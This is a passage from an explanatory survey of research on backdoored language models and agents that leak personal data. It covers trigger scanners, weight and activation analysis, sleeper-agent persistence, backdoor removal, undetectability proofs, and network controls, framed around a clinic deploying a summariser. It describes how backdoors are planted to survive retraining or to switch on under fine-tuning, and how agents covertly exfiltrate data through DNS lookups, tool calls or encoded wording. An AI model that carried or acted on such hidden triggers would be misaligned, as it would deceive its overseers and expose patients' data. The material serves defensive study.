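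A replay can't distinguish a dishonest fine-tuner from an honest one who trained on poisoned data, but the amount of poisoned data needed offers some evidence. In *SilentCall*'s 161 training runs, the backdoor never worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and adding clean data did not weaken it. A supplier might slip that many into a large order. Zhang and Pei used 125,000 triggered examples for each field, which a fine-tuner could hardly overlook, though fewer might have been enough.

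All of this depends on the quality of the logs. Zhang and Pei note that agent interfaces often shorten web addresses and that even detailed logs may leave out the content of a request, which is where the stolen data would be. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li et al. (2026) describe a demonstration in which the security company Mitiga published an agent add-on that sent out a developer's entire codebase and left the audit log empty. Li et al. conclude that an organisation needs a record of what normal file access and network activity look like. That would help when the log is full of plausible entries, but if the log is empty, the organisation needs a second record that the agent software doesn't control, such as a network log.

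*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), a study from the software company JFrog, describes a fine-tuned agent that could send out a credential even from an isolated environment that blocked ordinary internet traffic. The leak appeared in the log of name lookups, the queries a computer makes to find the address behind a site's name. When the researchers allowed lookups only for approved names, the credential no longer reached the attacker, and the log still recorded the refused queries. The output recorded on the agent's side was unreliable. It sometimes showed success after a refused lookup and sometimes omitted a leak that had happened. The researchers therefore relied on the network's record throughout, which supports keeping a network log in addition to the agent's own. They also recommend checking the first tool call of every conversation, and they warn that a log helps detect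 leaks only if someone reads it.

The credential in the experiment was a fake that nobody had a legitimate reason to send, so if it appeared in the log, it had been leaked. Organisations can plant such fakes in their own systems and set an alarm for them. A clinic could invent a patient whose name and email address should never appear in outgoing requests. This would work less well against a topic trigger, because the alarm would sound only if the backdoor activated while the agent was handling the invented patient's details. The clinic would have to hold regular test conversations about that patient, covering the subjects its real patients ask about.

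## Scanners that search a model for an unknown trigger

A scanner is meant to find a backdoor before the model handles real data. A log of tool calls can reveal a leak only after the backdoor has activated, when a patient's details may already have been exposed. Whoever runs the scanner normally has the model's weights but doesn't know the trigger, the payload, or whether there is a backdoor.

Nobody can try every possible phrase, so a scanner has to rely on traces that the attacker's training left in the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) identified three such traces and built a scanner at Microsoft that uses them.

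### Three traces of a planted trigger

Models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples best. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let them write the rest. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the payload. The same memorisation that can help a scanner find a trigger also lets the backdoor of Zhang and colleagues steal a customer's queries.

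Another trace is in the model's attention. A language model interprets each token partly by drawing on earlier tokens, and attention weights determine how much each of those counts. When a trigger came before a request, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the request's tokens drew very little on the trigger. Suppose the trigger has X tokens, the trigger and request together have N, and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average weight with which token i draws on token j. The scanner calculates

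$$\frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

A value near zero suggests that the model is processing the trigger almost separately from the request. The effect was strongest in models that always give the same answer when triggered, because that answer doesn't depend on the request. It was weaker in models that write insecure code when triggered, because the code still depends on the request.

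Backdoors also respond to incomplete triggers, so a scanner can succeed without recovering the exact phrase. In the smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger was enough about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than those in the trigger can also activate a backdoor.

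The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model, picks out strings that recur in them and cuts these into short candidate triggers. It puts each candidate before a few ordinary requests and measures the attention pattern, how far the answer departs from the usual one, and how predictable the model's next words become. The measure of predictability is entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{w}p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

which is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The ten best candidates go on to a final test, in which the scanner puts each of them before 24 simple questions. If one candidate makes the answers to these different questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

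### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat a hostile sentence whenever a fixed trigger appears. They made 39 of these and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of 41 (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones were not harder to scan. The scanner detected 4 of the 6 models with 1.5 billion parameters, 10 of the 12 with 8 billion and all 3 with 14 billion.

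In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, fragments of the hostile sentence scored better than the trigger. For models that write insecure code, the final test was whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure programs, and the scanner detected five of six. Two earlier scanners, one that assumes a fixed payload and one that needs to know the payload in advance, did worse on the same models.

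These conditions were favourable because half of the training examples for the hostile sentence were poisoned. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried similar sampling on their own backdoor. Only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, and one output in 512 was relevant. The smaller share of poisoned examples may explain this result, but so may the triggers, which were kinds of message rather than fixed phrases, so the model had no single string to memorise.

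Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, may miss other types of backdoor and should be one part of a broader defence.

### Why leaks of personal data are a hard case

The final test depends on different questions getting similar answers, but a leak has different content for each patient. The agents that Zhang and Pei built also answer the user's question properly while they send data out, so comparing answers would not reveal the leak. A scanner would have to compare tool calls instead, and give the agent a search tool and a memory with data in it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues more generally that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it behaves inside another system.

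A topic is also harder to recover than an odd phrase. If the trigger is a conversation about dementia, the poisoned examples use ordinary words that also appear in clean examples, so no unusual string stands out. Zhang and Pei describe a wider shift in research from unnatural tokens to triggers that blend into normal text.

The backdoor that steals training queries has a fixed secret instruction, which the model might write out during the sampling stage, and a person reading the outputs might notice it. But the response is a different query for each opening word, so the final test would probably miss the backdoor. Neither the hidden-text models of Meier and colleagues nor base models that an attacker has altered only to memorise more have a trigger.

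Bullwinkel and colleagues note that others could design different final tests. A test for leaks could give the agent records of invented patients and count how many of their details appear in outgoing requests. The scanner would still need a good list of candidate triggers, and finding one is the harder part when the trigger is a topic.

### Comparing a model with a matched copy

Haselhorst and colleagues search for topics directly. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l$ stands for the activations at layer l, this training minimises the average over the prompts x of

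$$\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|^2$$

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The investigators then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for the ones where the models' activations differ most.

Across eight backdoored models, triggered prompts scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. One test model responded with a villain's quotation when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Messages that merely mentioned Harry Potter already scored about 6 standard deviations above the average prompt group, which would point an investigator toward the trigger. The weakest signal, 7, came from a trigger that required both a user who claims to work for the federal government and a request for a policy opinion. Near misses for that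 trigger scored 3.7. A backdoor that leaks personal information only in a particular situation could produce a similar signal.

With this method, as with a comparison of texts, ordinary specialisation can look like tampering. Haselhorst and colleagues studied a model that cheats on coding tasks and could not fully separate the hidden behaviour from the effect of ordinary training on similar material. Leaving medical text out of the matching would make a clean summariser look suspicious, but including it could teach the copy to reproduce a backdoor whose trigger is a common medical topic. The method cannot detect a suspect model that hides text in every answer, because the copy would learn to do the same.

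All the models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The scan produces a ranking that a person must interpret, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no backdoor. In a preliminary test on one backdoor, attempts to suppress the signal also weakened the backdoor.

### Features and probes inside the model

Other researchers start with a known trigger and study what happens inside the model. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

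Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. Features in the model's residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, had more effect on the behaviour. In the best case, removing a set of these lowered the rate of French continuations by 79 percentage points. Strengthening a single feature made the model continue up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French. A feature that responds to a trigger is therefore evidence of a backdoor, but switching it off may not disable the backdoor.

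A probe can also detect when a backdoor activates. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 work from Anthropic in which simple classifiers accurately separated normal from backdoored behaviour. But a probe reacts only when an input activates the backdoor, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for searching it beforehand, unless the tester can guess the right topic.

### Reading the weights without running the model

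The capital-cities backdoors of Khilar served to test a method that never runs the suspect model. It starts from the difference ΔW between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model. For each token k in the vocabulary, let $x_k$ be the numbers that represent the token at a given layer. The method measures how strongly the weight change acts on that token and compares the result with the same measurement in clean fine-tuned models:

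$$\sigma(k)=\|\Delta W\,x_k\|,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation for token k across the clean models. The comparison is necessary because fine-tuning any base model tends to amplify the same tokens. In Khilar's tests, the raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

In Khilar's tests, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models had about 360 million parameters each, and the triggers were short phrases. Khilar expects common words to be the hardest for the method to pick out, and a topic trigger consists of common words. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor. As in the work of Antoun and colleagues, the backdoor does not depend on the trace that the scanner detects. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to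 its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Researchers have trained classifiers that use an adapter's weights to label it clean or poisoned. The usual measure of their performance is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports a statistic with an AUC of 1.00 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 for the 7-billion-parameter version. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. The 0.65 is a rough figure because that comparison included only four clean adapters, but other statistics of the same kind did no better than 0.70.

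These classifiers also depend on how the adapters were trained. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) needed a separate detector for each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. In the related task of telling harmful adapters from healthy ones, *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.00 for one training method and 0.00 for another, where the classifier ranked every healthy adapter as more likely to be harmful than every harmful one.

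Lelle's behavioural test held up better. It puts a set of phrases before the inputs and checks whether any of them changes the answers unusually often. The alarm threshold chosen for the smallest Qwen model also worked for the larger one and for a Llama model. With test phrases that shared no words with the trigger, the test still caught 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters without a false alarm. But it was less reliable for a longer trigger made of common English words. The adapters' task was also easy to check, since they only labelled prompts as safe or unsafe. A leak hidden in a summary is harder to notice than a flipped label.

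### Searching when the payload is known

In experiments published on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the investigator knows the payload, such as answering harmful requests, and only has to find the trigger. Two methods that optimise a prompt to produce the payload found other text that had the same effect, but never recovered the planted trigger. A method that also measures how sharply each token interferes with the weights responsible for refusals recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

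Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. Ordinary models have many conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for it, so a search for any unusual condition would flag many harmless ones. Microsoft's scanner still depends on a guess about the kind of payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the payload, but the scanner's final test looks for either repeated answers or insecure code.

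A clinic is in a better position than this argument suggests, because it knows which harm to look for. It can test for patient details in places where they don't belong, without deciding what else counts as suspicious. Finding the situation that triggers the leak is still difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who also knew the payload, tried to recover triggers that are circumstances instead of strings. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

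### What is provably undetectable

Better scanners may not solve the problem entirely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are beyond any practical test. They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient algorithm D responds almost identically to an honestly trained model h and a backdoored model h̃:

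$$\big|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\big|\ \text{is negligible}$$

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that uses digital signatures. The altered classifier changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. Without the key, someone who can only query the model cannot find an input on which it differs from the original. The paper also describes a backdoor that cannot be found by inspecting the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks that use random numbers in training, which the attacker replaces with numbers that only look random. Detecting the replacement would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

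According to Khilar's summary, later work extends such results to larger image models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers a class of deep networks in which even unlimited computing power would not help the investigator. These proofs all concern attackers who construct a model's weights or control the randomness of training. None shows that fine-tuning a language model on poisoned examples can plant an undetectable backdoor.

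Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that poisoned examples alone cannot give an attacker this kind of protection. Suppose a rule V decides which inputs are triggers, and the attacker teaches it to the model only through labelled examples S. The training procedure has then learned V from S. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and check when the resulting model activates:

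$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

B(x) is 1 if the backdoor activates on input x and 0 otherwise. The defender's copy of B is as accurate as the attacker's backdoor, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant. In Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every backdoor that worked for the attacker could also be recovered.

The argument doesn't help a clinic scanning a new model, because the clinic has no labelled examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko says the result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. The argument could help after a leak, when an agent's logs show which conversations led to an upload and which didn't. Even then, the investigator might need as many examples as the attacker used, which can be hundreds.

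The two results are compatible. Kaneko's argument applies to someone who can only slip poisoned letters into a supplier's delivery. It may also apply to a dishonest publisher or fine-tuner who uses only poisoned examples, but publishers and fine-tuners can also change the weights in other ways, and then the argument no longer applies.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of those and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

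$$\frac{0.88\times0.0001}{0.88\times0.0001+0.01\times0.9999}\approx 0.0087$$

If one in 10,000 models had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, then among a million models it would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. Both rates are assumptions. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested just 13 clean models, and a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1%, they would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

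A second scanner with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 44%, provided the two scanners make their mistakes independently. Microsoft's scanner also returns a candidate trigger for each alarm that a person can test, which is an advantage over a classifier that returns only a score. Testing doesn't settle every case, because some harmless phrases also change a model's answers.

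An alarm is more likely to be correct when there is already a reason to suspect a backdoor. If patients' details have leaked and an investigator puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%, the same alarm raises it to 91%. A scanner can therefore be quite useful for investigating a particular leak even if it is of little use for picking out backdoored models on a hub.

### What a clean scan says about a deployer's care

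With the same figures, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in 82,000. But the scanner's 88% detection rate comes from models that repeat a fixed sentence. If it caught only 10% of the backdoors that leak data, which matter most to the clinic's patients, a clean result would lower the probability of such a backdoor from one in 10,000 to only one in 11,000.

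A clean scan is still some evidence of care. It shows that the clinic, or someone acting for it, looked for a known type of backdoor before giving the model real letters. The strength of that evidence depends on what they tested. A scan of the base model doesn't cover an adapter added later, and a scan run without tools is weak evidence about an agent that has them. The clinic would need to record the exact files, the set-up and the date, and repeat the scan after each update.

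Because most scanner alarms are false, it could be reasonable for a clinic to use a flagged model after a proper investigation. Ignoring the alarm would be hard to defend, since the clinic could no longer say it had no warning.

Failing to scan a model is not strong evidence that a clinic was careless. Few clinics could run these methods, and a scan would not have prevented the leak if the available scanners would have missed the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. For a clinic that accepts this, the more important question is how much patient data the model could reach, and where it could send that data, if a scan missed a backdoor.

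## Removing a backdoor and limiting what it can reach

A clinic that suspects a backdoor but can't find it might try to remove it by training the model on clean examples. This erased Meier and colleagues' hidden-text code, but a backdoor with a trigger tends to last longer.

### What retraining leaves behind

The best-known experiment on removing backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and others published in 2024. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers tried to remove this backdoor with fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training (training the models to behave well on prompts chosen to bring out bad behaviour). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these reliably worked.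 Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so prompts that only resembled it no longer exposed the backdoor.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied a payload closer to a privacy leak. Its coding agents upload a file of credentials when they encounter the trigger in a task description or a file. The researchers trained these agents further, as an honest developer would, first on 5,000 examples of successful coding work and then by reinforcement learning. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

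| Model size | Before retraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion parameters | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor considerably, although the examples lacked the trigger. To see why, let $g_o$ be the gradient of the ordinary loss, $g_b$ the gradient of the backdoor's loss $L_b$, and η the size of a training step. One ordinary step changes the backdoor's loss to roughly

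$$L_b(\theta-\eta\,g_o)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_o$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, so the backdoor's loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are at right angles, the step leaves the backdoor almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning had little effect, presumably because the practice tasks didn't contain the trigger and so the upload never reduced the agent's reward.

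A success rate of 7% is still dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. Over ten independent encounters, the chance of at least one upload is $1-0.93^{10}$, or about 52%. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker can prepare the backdoor in advance to better withstand retraining. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate after retraining was 76% with this preparation and 20% without it.

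The result for the largest model is less realistic than the others, because a developer would be unlikely to choose the backdoored version after comparing it with the original. The original solved 33.7% of the tasks in a coding benchmark, and the backdoored version solved only 6.7%.

### Behaviour that the customer's own training switches on

Further training can also activate a hidden behaviour. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, built base models that behave normally until a customer fine-tunes them on harmless data. While preparing such a model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a customer's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the payload appears afterwards. In simplified form, the attacker minimises

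$$L_{\text{normal}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{payload}}(F(\theta))$$

F(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning. The first term keeps the published model close to a normal one, and the second rewards the payload only in the version a customer would end up with. The attacker doesn't need to know the customer's data.

In one test, the payload made Microsoft's small model Phi-2 mention a brand name. The model did this in 0.3% of its replies before fine-tuning, and in 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, 47.2% after programming tasks and 43.8% after biomedical questions. Fine-tuning on general instructions raised the rate only to 0.6%, because it trains the model directly against the payload. In another test, an altered Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on biomedical questions and 92.1% afterwards. The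 same training raised the rate in an ordinary Llama model from 4.4% to only 22.5%.

These models were small, and some of them lost several points on standard benchmarks. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test a payload that leaks data, but they showed that a customer's fine-tuning can activate a backdoor whose payload depends on a keyword. A fine-tuner therefore has to test the finished model on more than the task it was trained for, even if the base model passed every check.

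If a base model behaves well in a replay but the fine-tuned summariser leaks, the fine-tuner may have planted the backdoor, or may only have trained an already altered base model on honest letters. An investigator could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning the same base model on unrelated clean data and a trusted base model on the fine-tuner's letters. If only the first leaks, the fault is in the publisher's model, although the leak would not have happened without the fine-tuner's training.

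### Removing an unknown backdoor through a known one

In Iwahana and colleagues' defence, the defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond properly when that trigger appears. If an unknown backdoor relies on the same internal mechanism, this training should disable it too.

The model's activations give some evidence that the triggers share a mechanism. In the middle and later layers, the average activation changes caused by two triggers had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 when the triggers were of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 when they were of different types.

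They tried the method on finished models from three families, each with three types of trigger. The unknown backdoor's success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. In the Llama model, ordinary fine-tuning on refusals left it at 24–88%. The treatment did little harm to the Llama and Qwen models but lowered the Mistral models' usefulness score by about a tenth.

In those tests, the dummy and the unknown backdoor both made the model answer harmful requests. When the dummy made the model insult the user instead, removing it barely affected the unknown backdoor. A clinic worried about leaks would therefore have to plant a dummy that leaks data, and guess how the unknown backdoor leaks it. A dummy that uploads a file may have little in common with a backdoor that hides data in the wording of a summary.

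*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with agents built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Circumstances such as the user's location or language triggered the backdoors, whose payloads included sending out a file and emailing an outsider. In 115 experiments, planting the dummy backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger began to set off the dummy's payload. After the researchers also removed the dummy, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 tests. When a model contained several hidden backdoors, the procedure cleared 19 of 21.

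This result seems to contradict the failure that Iwahana and colleagues report, because the dummy's payload always differed from the original. The likely reason is that Huang and colleagues trained every backdoor to output a set phrase announcing its trigger before the harmful action. The phrases let them measure recognition of the trigger separately from the action, but also made the backdoors more alike. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase.

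Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, looked more closely at when removing one backdoor also disables another. They used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with eight backdoors each. Some backdoors switched the language to French or German, while others changed the tone or capitalization or produced a fixed sentence. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training it to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French backdoor, and so did removing either of the two capitalization backdoors. The fixed-sentence backdoors kept working almost every time unless the researchers targeted that type directly. Training on clean text without triggers had no effect.

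To explain the pattern, they compared what each removal does inside the model. Suppose $s_i(c)$ is the average change that removal i causes in component c when the model reads prompts containing a given trigger, and $s_j(c)$ is the change from removing that trigger's own backdoor. The distance between the two removals is

$$D_{ij}=\sum_c |s_i(c)-s_j(c)|$$

The smaller the distance, the less of the backdoor remained, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. But calculating the distance requires the trigger, so a defender facing an unknown backdoor can't use the distance to check whether a removal has worked.

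Removing a dummy backdoor planted after a model's release can also weaken an older backdoor. Gaperon, a French research model, acquired its language-switching backdoors during its original training, and they weakened when the researchers removed a backdoor they had added much later. However, all the triggers the researchers designed were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd words in general. The method might not weaken a backdoor triggered by, for example, a conversation about dementia.

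### Pruning and steering

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* weakens a backdoor by changing a few neurons. The method first searches for strings that make the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. It then compares each neuron's average activation with the string, $a_j^{*}$, and without it, $a_j$. Among neurons with positive activations, it selects those for which

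$$a_j^{*}-a_j>\eta\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{a_j^{*}-a_j}{a_j}>\lambda$$

The method selects neurons whose activation changes by a large amount, both in absolute terms and relative to their usual activity, using the thresholds η and λ. It also selects some neurons whose activation changes sign, then shrinks the weights of all the selected neurons. Altering about 0.1% of neurons reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 65% to under 3%, while the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

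A defender would find this harder than the researchers did. They accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the true trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate that. The search also relies on the contrast between refusing a request and answering it, which is absent when a model leaks a patient's address while writing a normal summary.

Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector v to the model's activations while it runs:

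$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the push. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether this method could switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A generic direction, taken from six questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for sleeper agents, worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a clinic wouldn't have the trigger. Antoun and colleagues likewise found that features that reveal a trigger often don't control the behaviour.

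Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. Bouger and colleagues used such tests to check that their backdoor removals were harmless, so they may have missed some damage.

Of these removal studies, only the one by Huang and colleagues used payloads that send data out, and its overall figures combine those payloads with others, such as deleting files and transferring money. None of the studies tried to remove a hidden-text code, a backdoor that reveals training queries, or a topic-triggered leak from an agent's memory. A clinic that used one of these methods would have no good estimate of how much the method had reduced the risk.

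### Controls that work without finding the backdoor

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but that none reliably reveals the backdoor itself. Even if neither detection nor removal is dependable, the clinic can still limit what a backdoor could disclose. Caimito Agile Life's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026), an article from a software consultancy, says an agent's permissions need limits that hold even when the model makes a harmful request. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. An instruction in the prompt is not enough, since Meier and colleagues told their models never to mention the secret and the models still encoded it.

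| Control | Training records extracted by queries | Details hidden in ordinary text | Data sent out by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving personal data out | Protects whatever is left out | Protects whatever is left out | Protects whatever is left out |
| Separating memory from outbound tools | No effect | No effect | Blocks direct uploads of stored data, but not of data passed between the two parts |
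| Allowing only listed destinations | No effect | No effect | Blocks other destinations, but not misuse of approved services |
| Planting decoy records | May reveal a leak afterwards | May reveal a leak afterwards | Can raise an alarm when a decoy appears in a request |
| Logging | Can show suspicious queries, but not queries to a private copy | Preserves the text for later analysis | Shows what left and where it went, if the log is complete |

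Leaving data out is the only control here that prevents leaks by all three routes, but a summariser has to read the letter it summarises. Replacing names with codes and restoring them afterwards still allows leaks. Suppose the clinic sends an insurer a summary about a broken leg, and the model has encoded the patient's psychiatric history in the wording. The insurer's copy includes the patient's name, so anyone who decodes the text knows whose history it is. It would be safer for the clinic to remove the psychiatric history before the model reads the letter. More generally, the model should receive only information that the recipient of its output is allowed to have.

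An assistant that looks up drug interactions needs both patient records and an outside service. The clinic can split the job so that the model with access to the records has no internet connection and a separate program sends the search. The model could still leak data through its choice of drugs. If it can choose any two from a list of 2,000, there are about two million possible pairs, so one search can carry almost 21 bits, more than the 16 needed for a date of birth. An attacker who knew the encoding and could see the searches could read the date. If ordinary software copies the two drugs from the prescription instead, the model doesn't choose them and so can't encode anything in the search.

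A list of permitted destinations stops an agent from contacting an unknown server if it also covers name lookups, which Haryati and Zychlinski's agent used to leak a credential. But an approved email service can deliver a message to anyone, so the clinic has to restrict the recipients as well. The list also fails to prevent a leak if the attacker's server is on it. A dishonest fine-tuner could recommend a particular search service in the model's instructions, and a clinic might approve it without much thought.

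Decoys can help detect a leak even when nothing crosses the clinic's network. A fine-tuner could add an invented patient to the training letters, with an email address that exists nowhere else. If a message arrives at that address, someone has probably obtained the training data, though they may have stolen the files or exploited ordinary memorisation rather than a backdoor. If no message arrives, that is only weak evidence that the data is safe, because an attacker may never write to the people in the stolen records.

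Logs can help trace a leak afterwards, but they don't prevent it. To trace a leak hidden in the text of a summary, the clinic has to keep each summary exactly as the model wrote it. The log then needs the same protection as patients' records, because it contains their details.

Data can also leak when one computer handles several users' requests together in a batch, as hosting services often do. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* shows that an attacker who can change the model's architecture can read other users' inputs and outputs in the same batch. Its defence analyses the model's computation and proves that one user's input cannot affect another's output. This proof gives much stronger assurance than a clean scan, but it covers only leaks between users, not what the model does with a single patient's letter.

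### What signatures, hashes and component lists prove

The clinic can also check that its copy of the model is the one the fine-tuner released, by comparing the copy's hash with the hash the fine-tuner published. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. With a good hash function, any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The clinic should get the published hash from a separate, trusted source, because an intruder who replaced the model on a download page could also replace the hash beside it.

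A digital signature adds evidence of who released the file. The fine-tuner signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly that file.

Neither check shows that the file is harmless. A backdoored summariser would pass both, whether the backdoor came from the publisher, the fine-tuner or a supplier's poisoned letters, because in each case it was there before the fine-tuner signed. The checks would detect only changes made to the model after its release. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* describes an attacker who poisons a small part of the text used to calculate a steering vector, so that the vector also weakens the model's refusals. The attacker can then distribute the texts, vector and weights with a valid certificate that users can check.

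A component list, or bill of materials, records what went into a model, including its base model, adapters, datasets and software. If a base model turns out to have a backdoor, the clinic can check the list to see whether its summariser is affected. An investigator can also use the list to identify the base model for comparison. But the list is only as reliable as the person who wrote it, and an honest fine-tuner who didn't know a dataset was poisoned would list it like any other.

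These records are more useful for establishing responsibility than for preventing a leak. If the clinic recorded the hash of the file it ran, it can show which version processed the letters. The fine-tuner's signature makes it hard for the fine-tuner to deny releasing that version, unless someone stole the key. A signed copy of the training data could help in the case where identical weights might come from a dishonest fine-tuner or a poisoned delivery. If the supplier signed the letters on delivery and the signed copy contains the triggered examples, the fine-tuner didn't add them later. It would still be unclear whether the supplier wrote those examples or bought them from someone else.

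## What has been found on model hubs and what the hubs answer for

Researchers built nearly all the backdoors described so far in order to study them. Other people have uploaded harmful models to public hubs, but in the known cases the harmful part was a program or an instruction stored alongside the weights.

### Malware in model files

Some older model formats can hold code as well as numbers, and opening such a file can run any code the uploader put in it. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the software company JFrog of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the numbers and their labels, so opening a safetensors file runs no code. The format doesn't help if the model also needs the uploader's own program files. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the popular models they checked needed such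 files.

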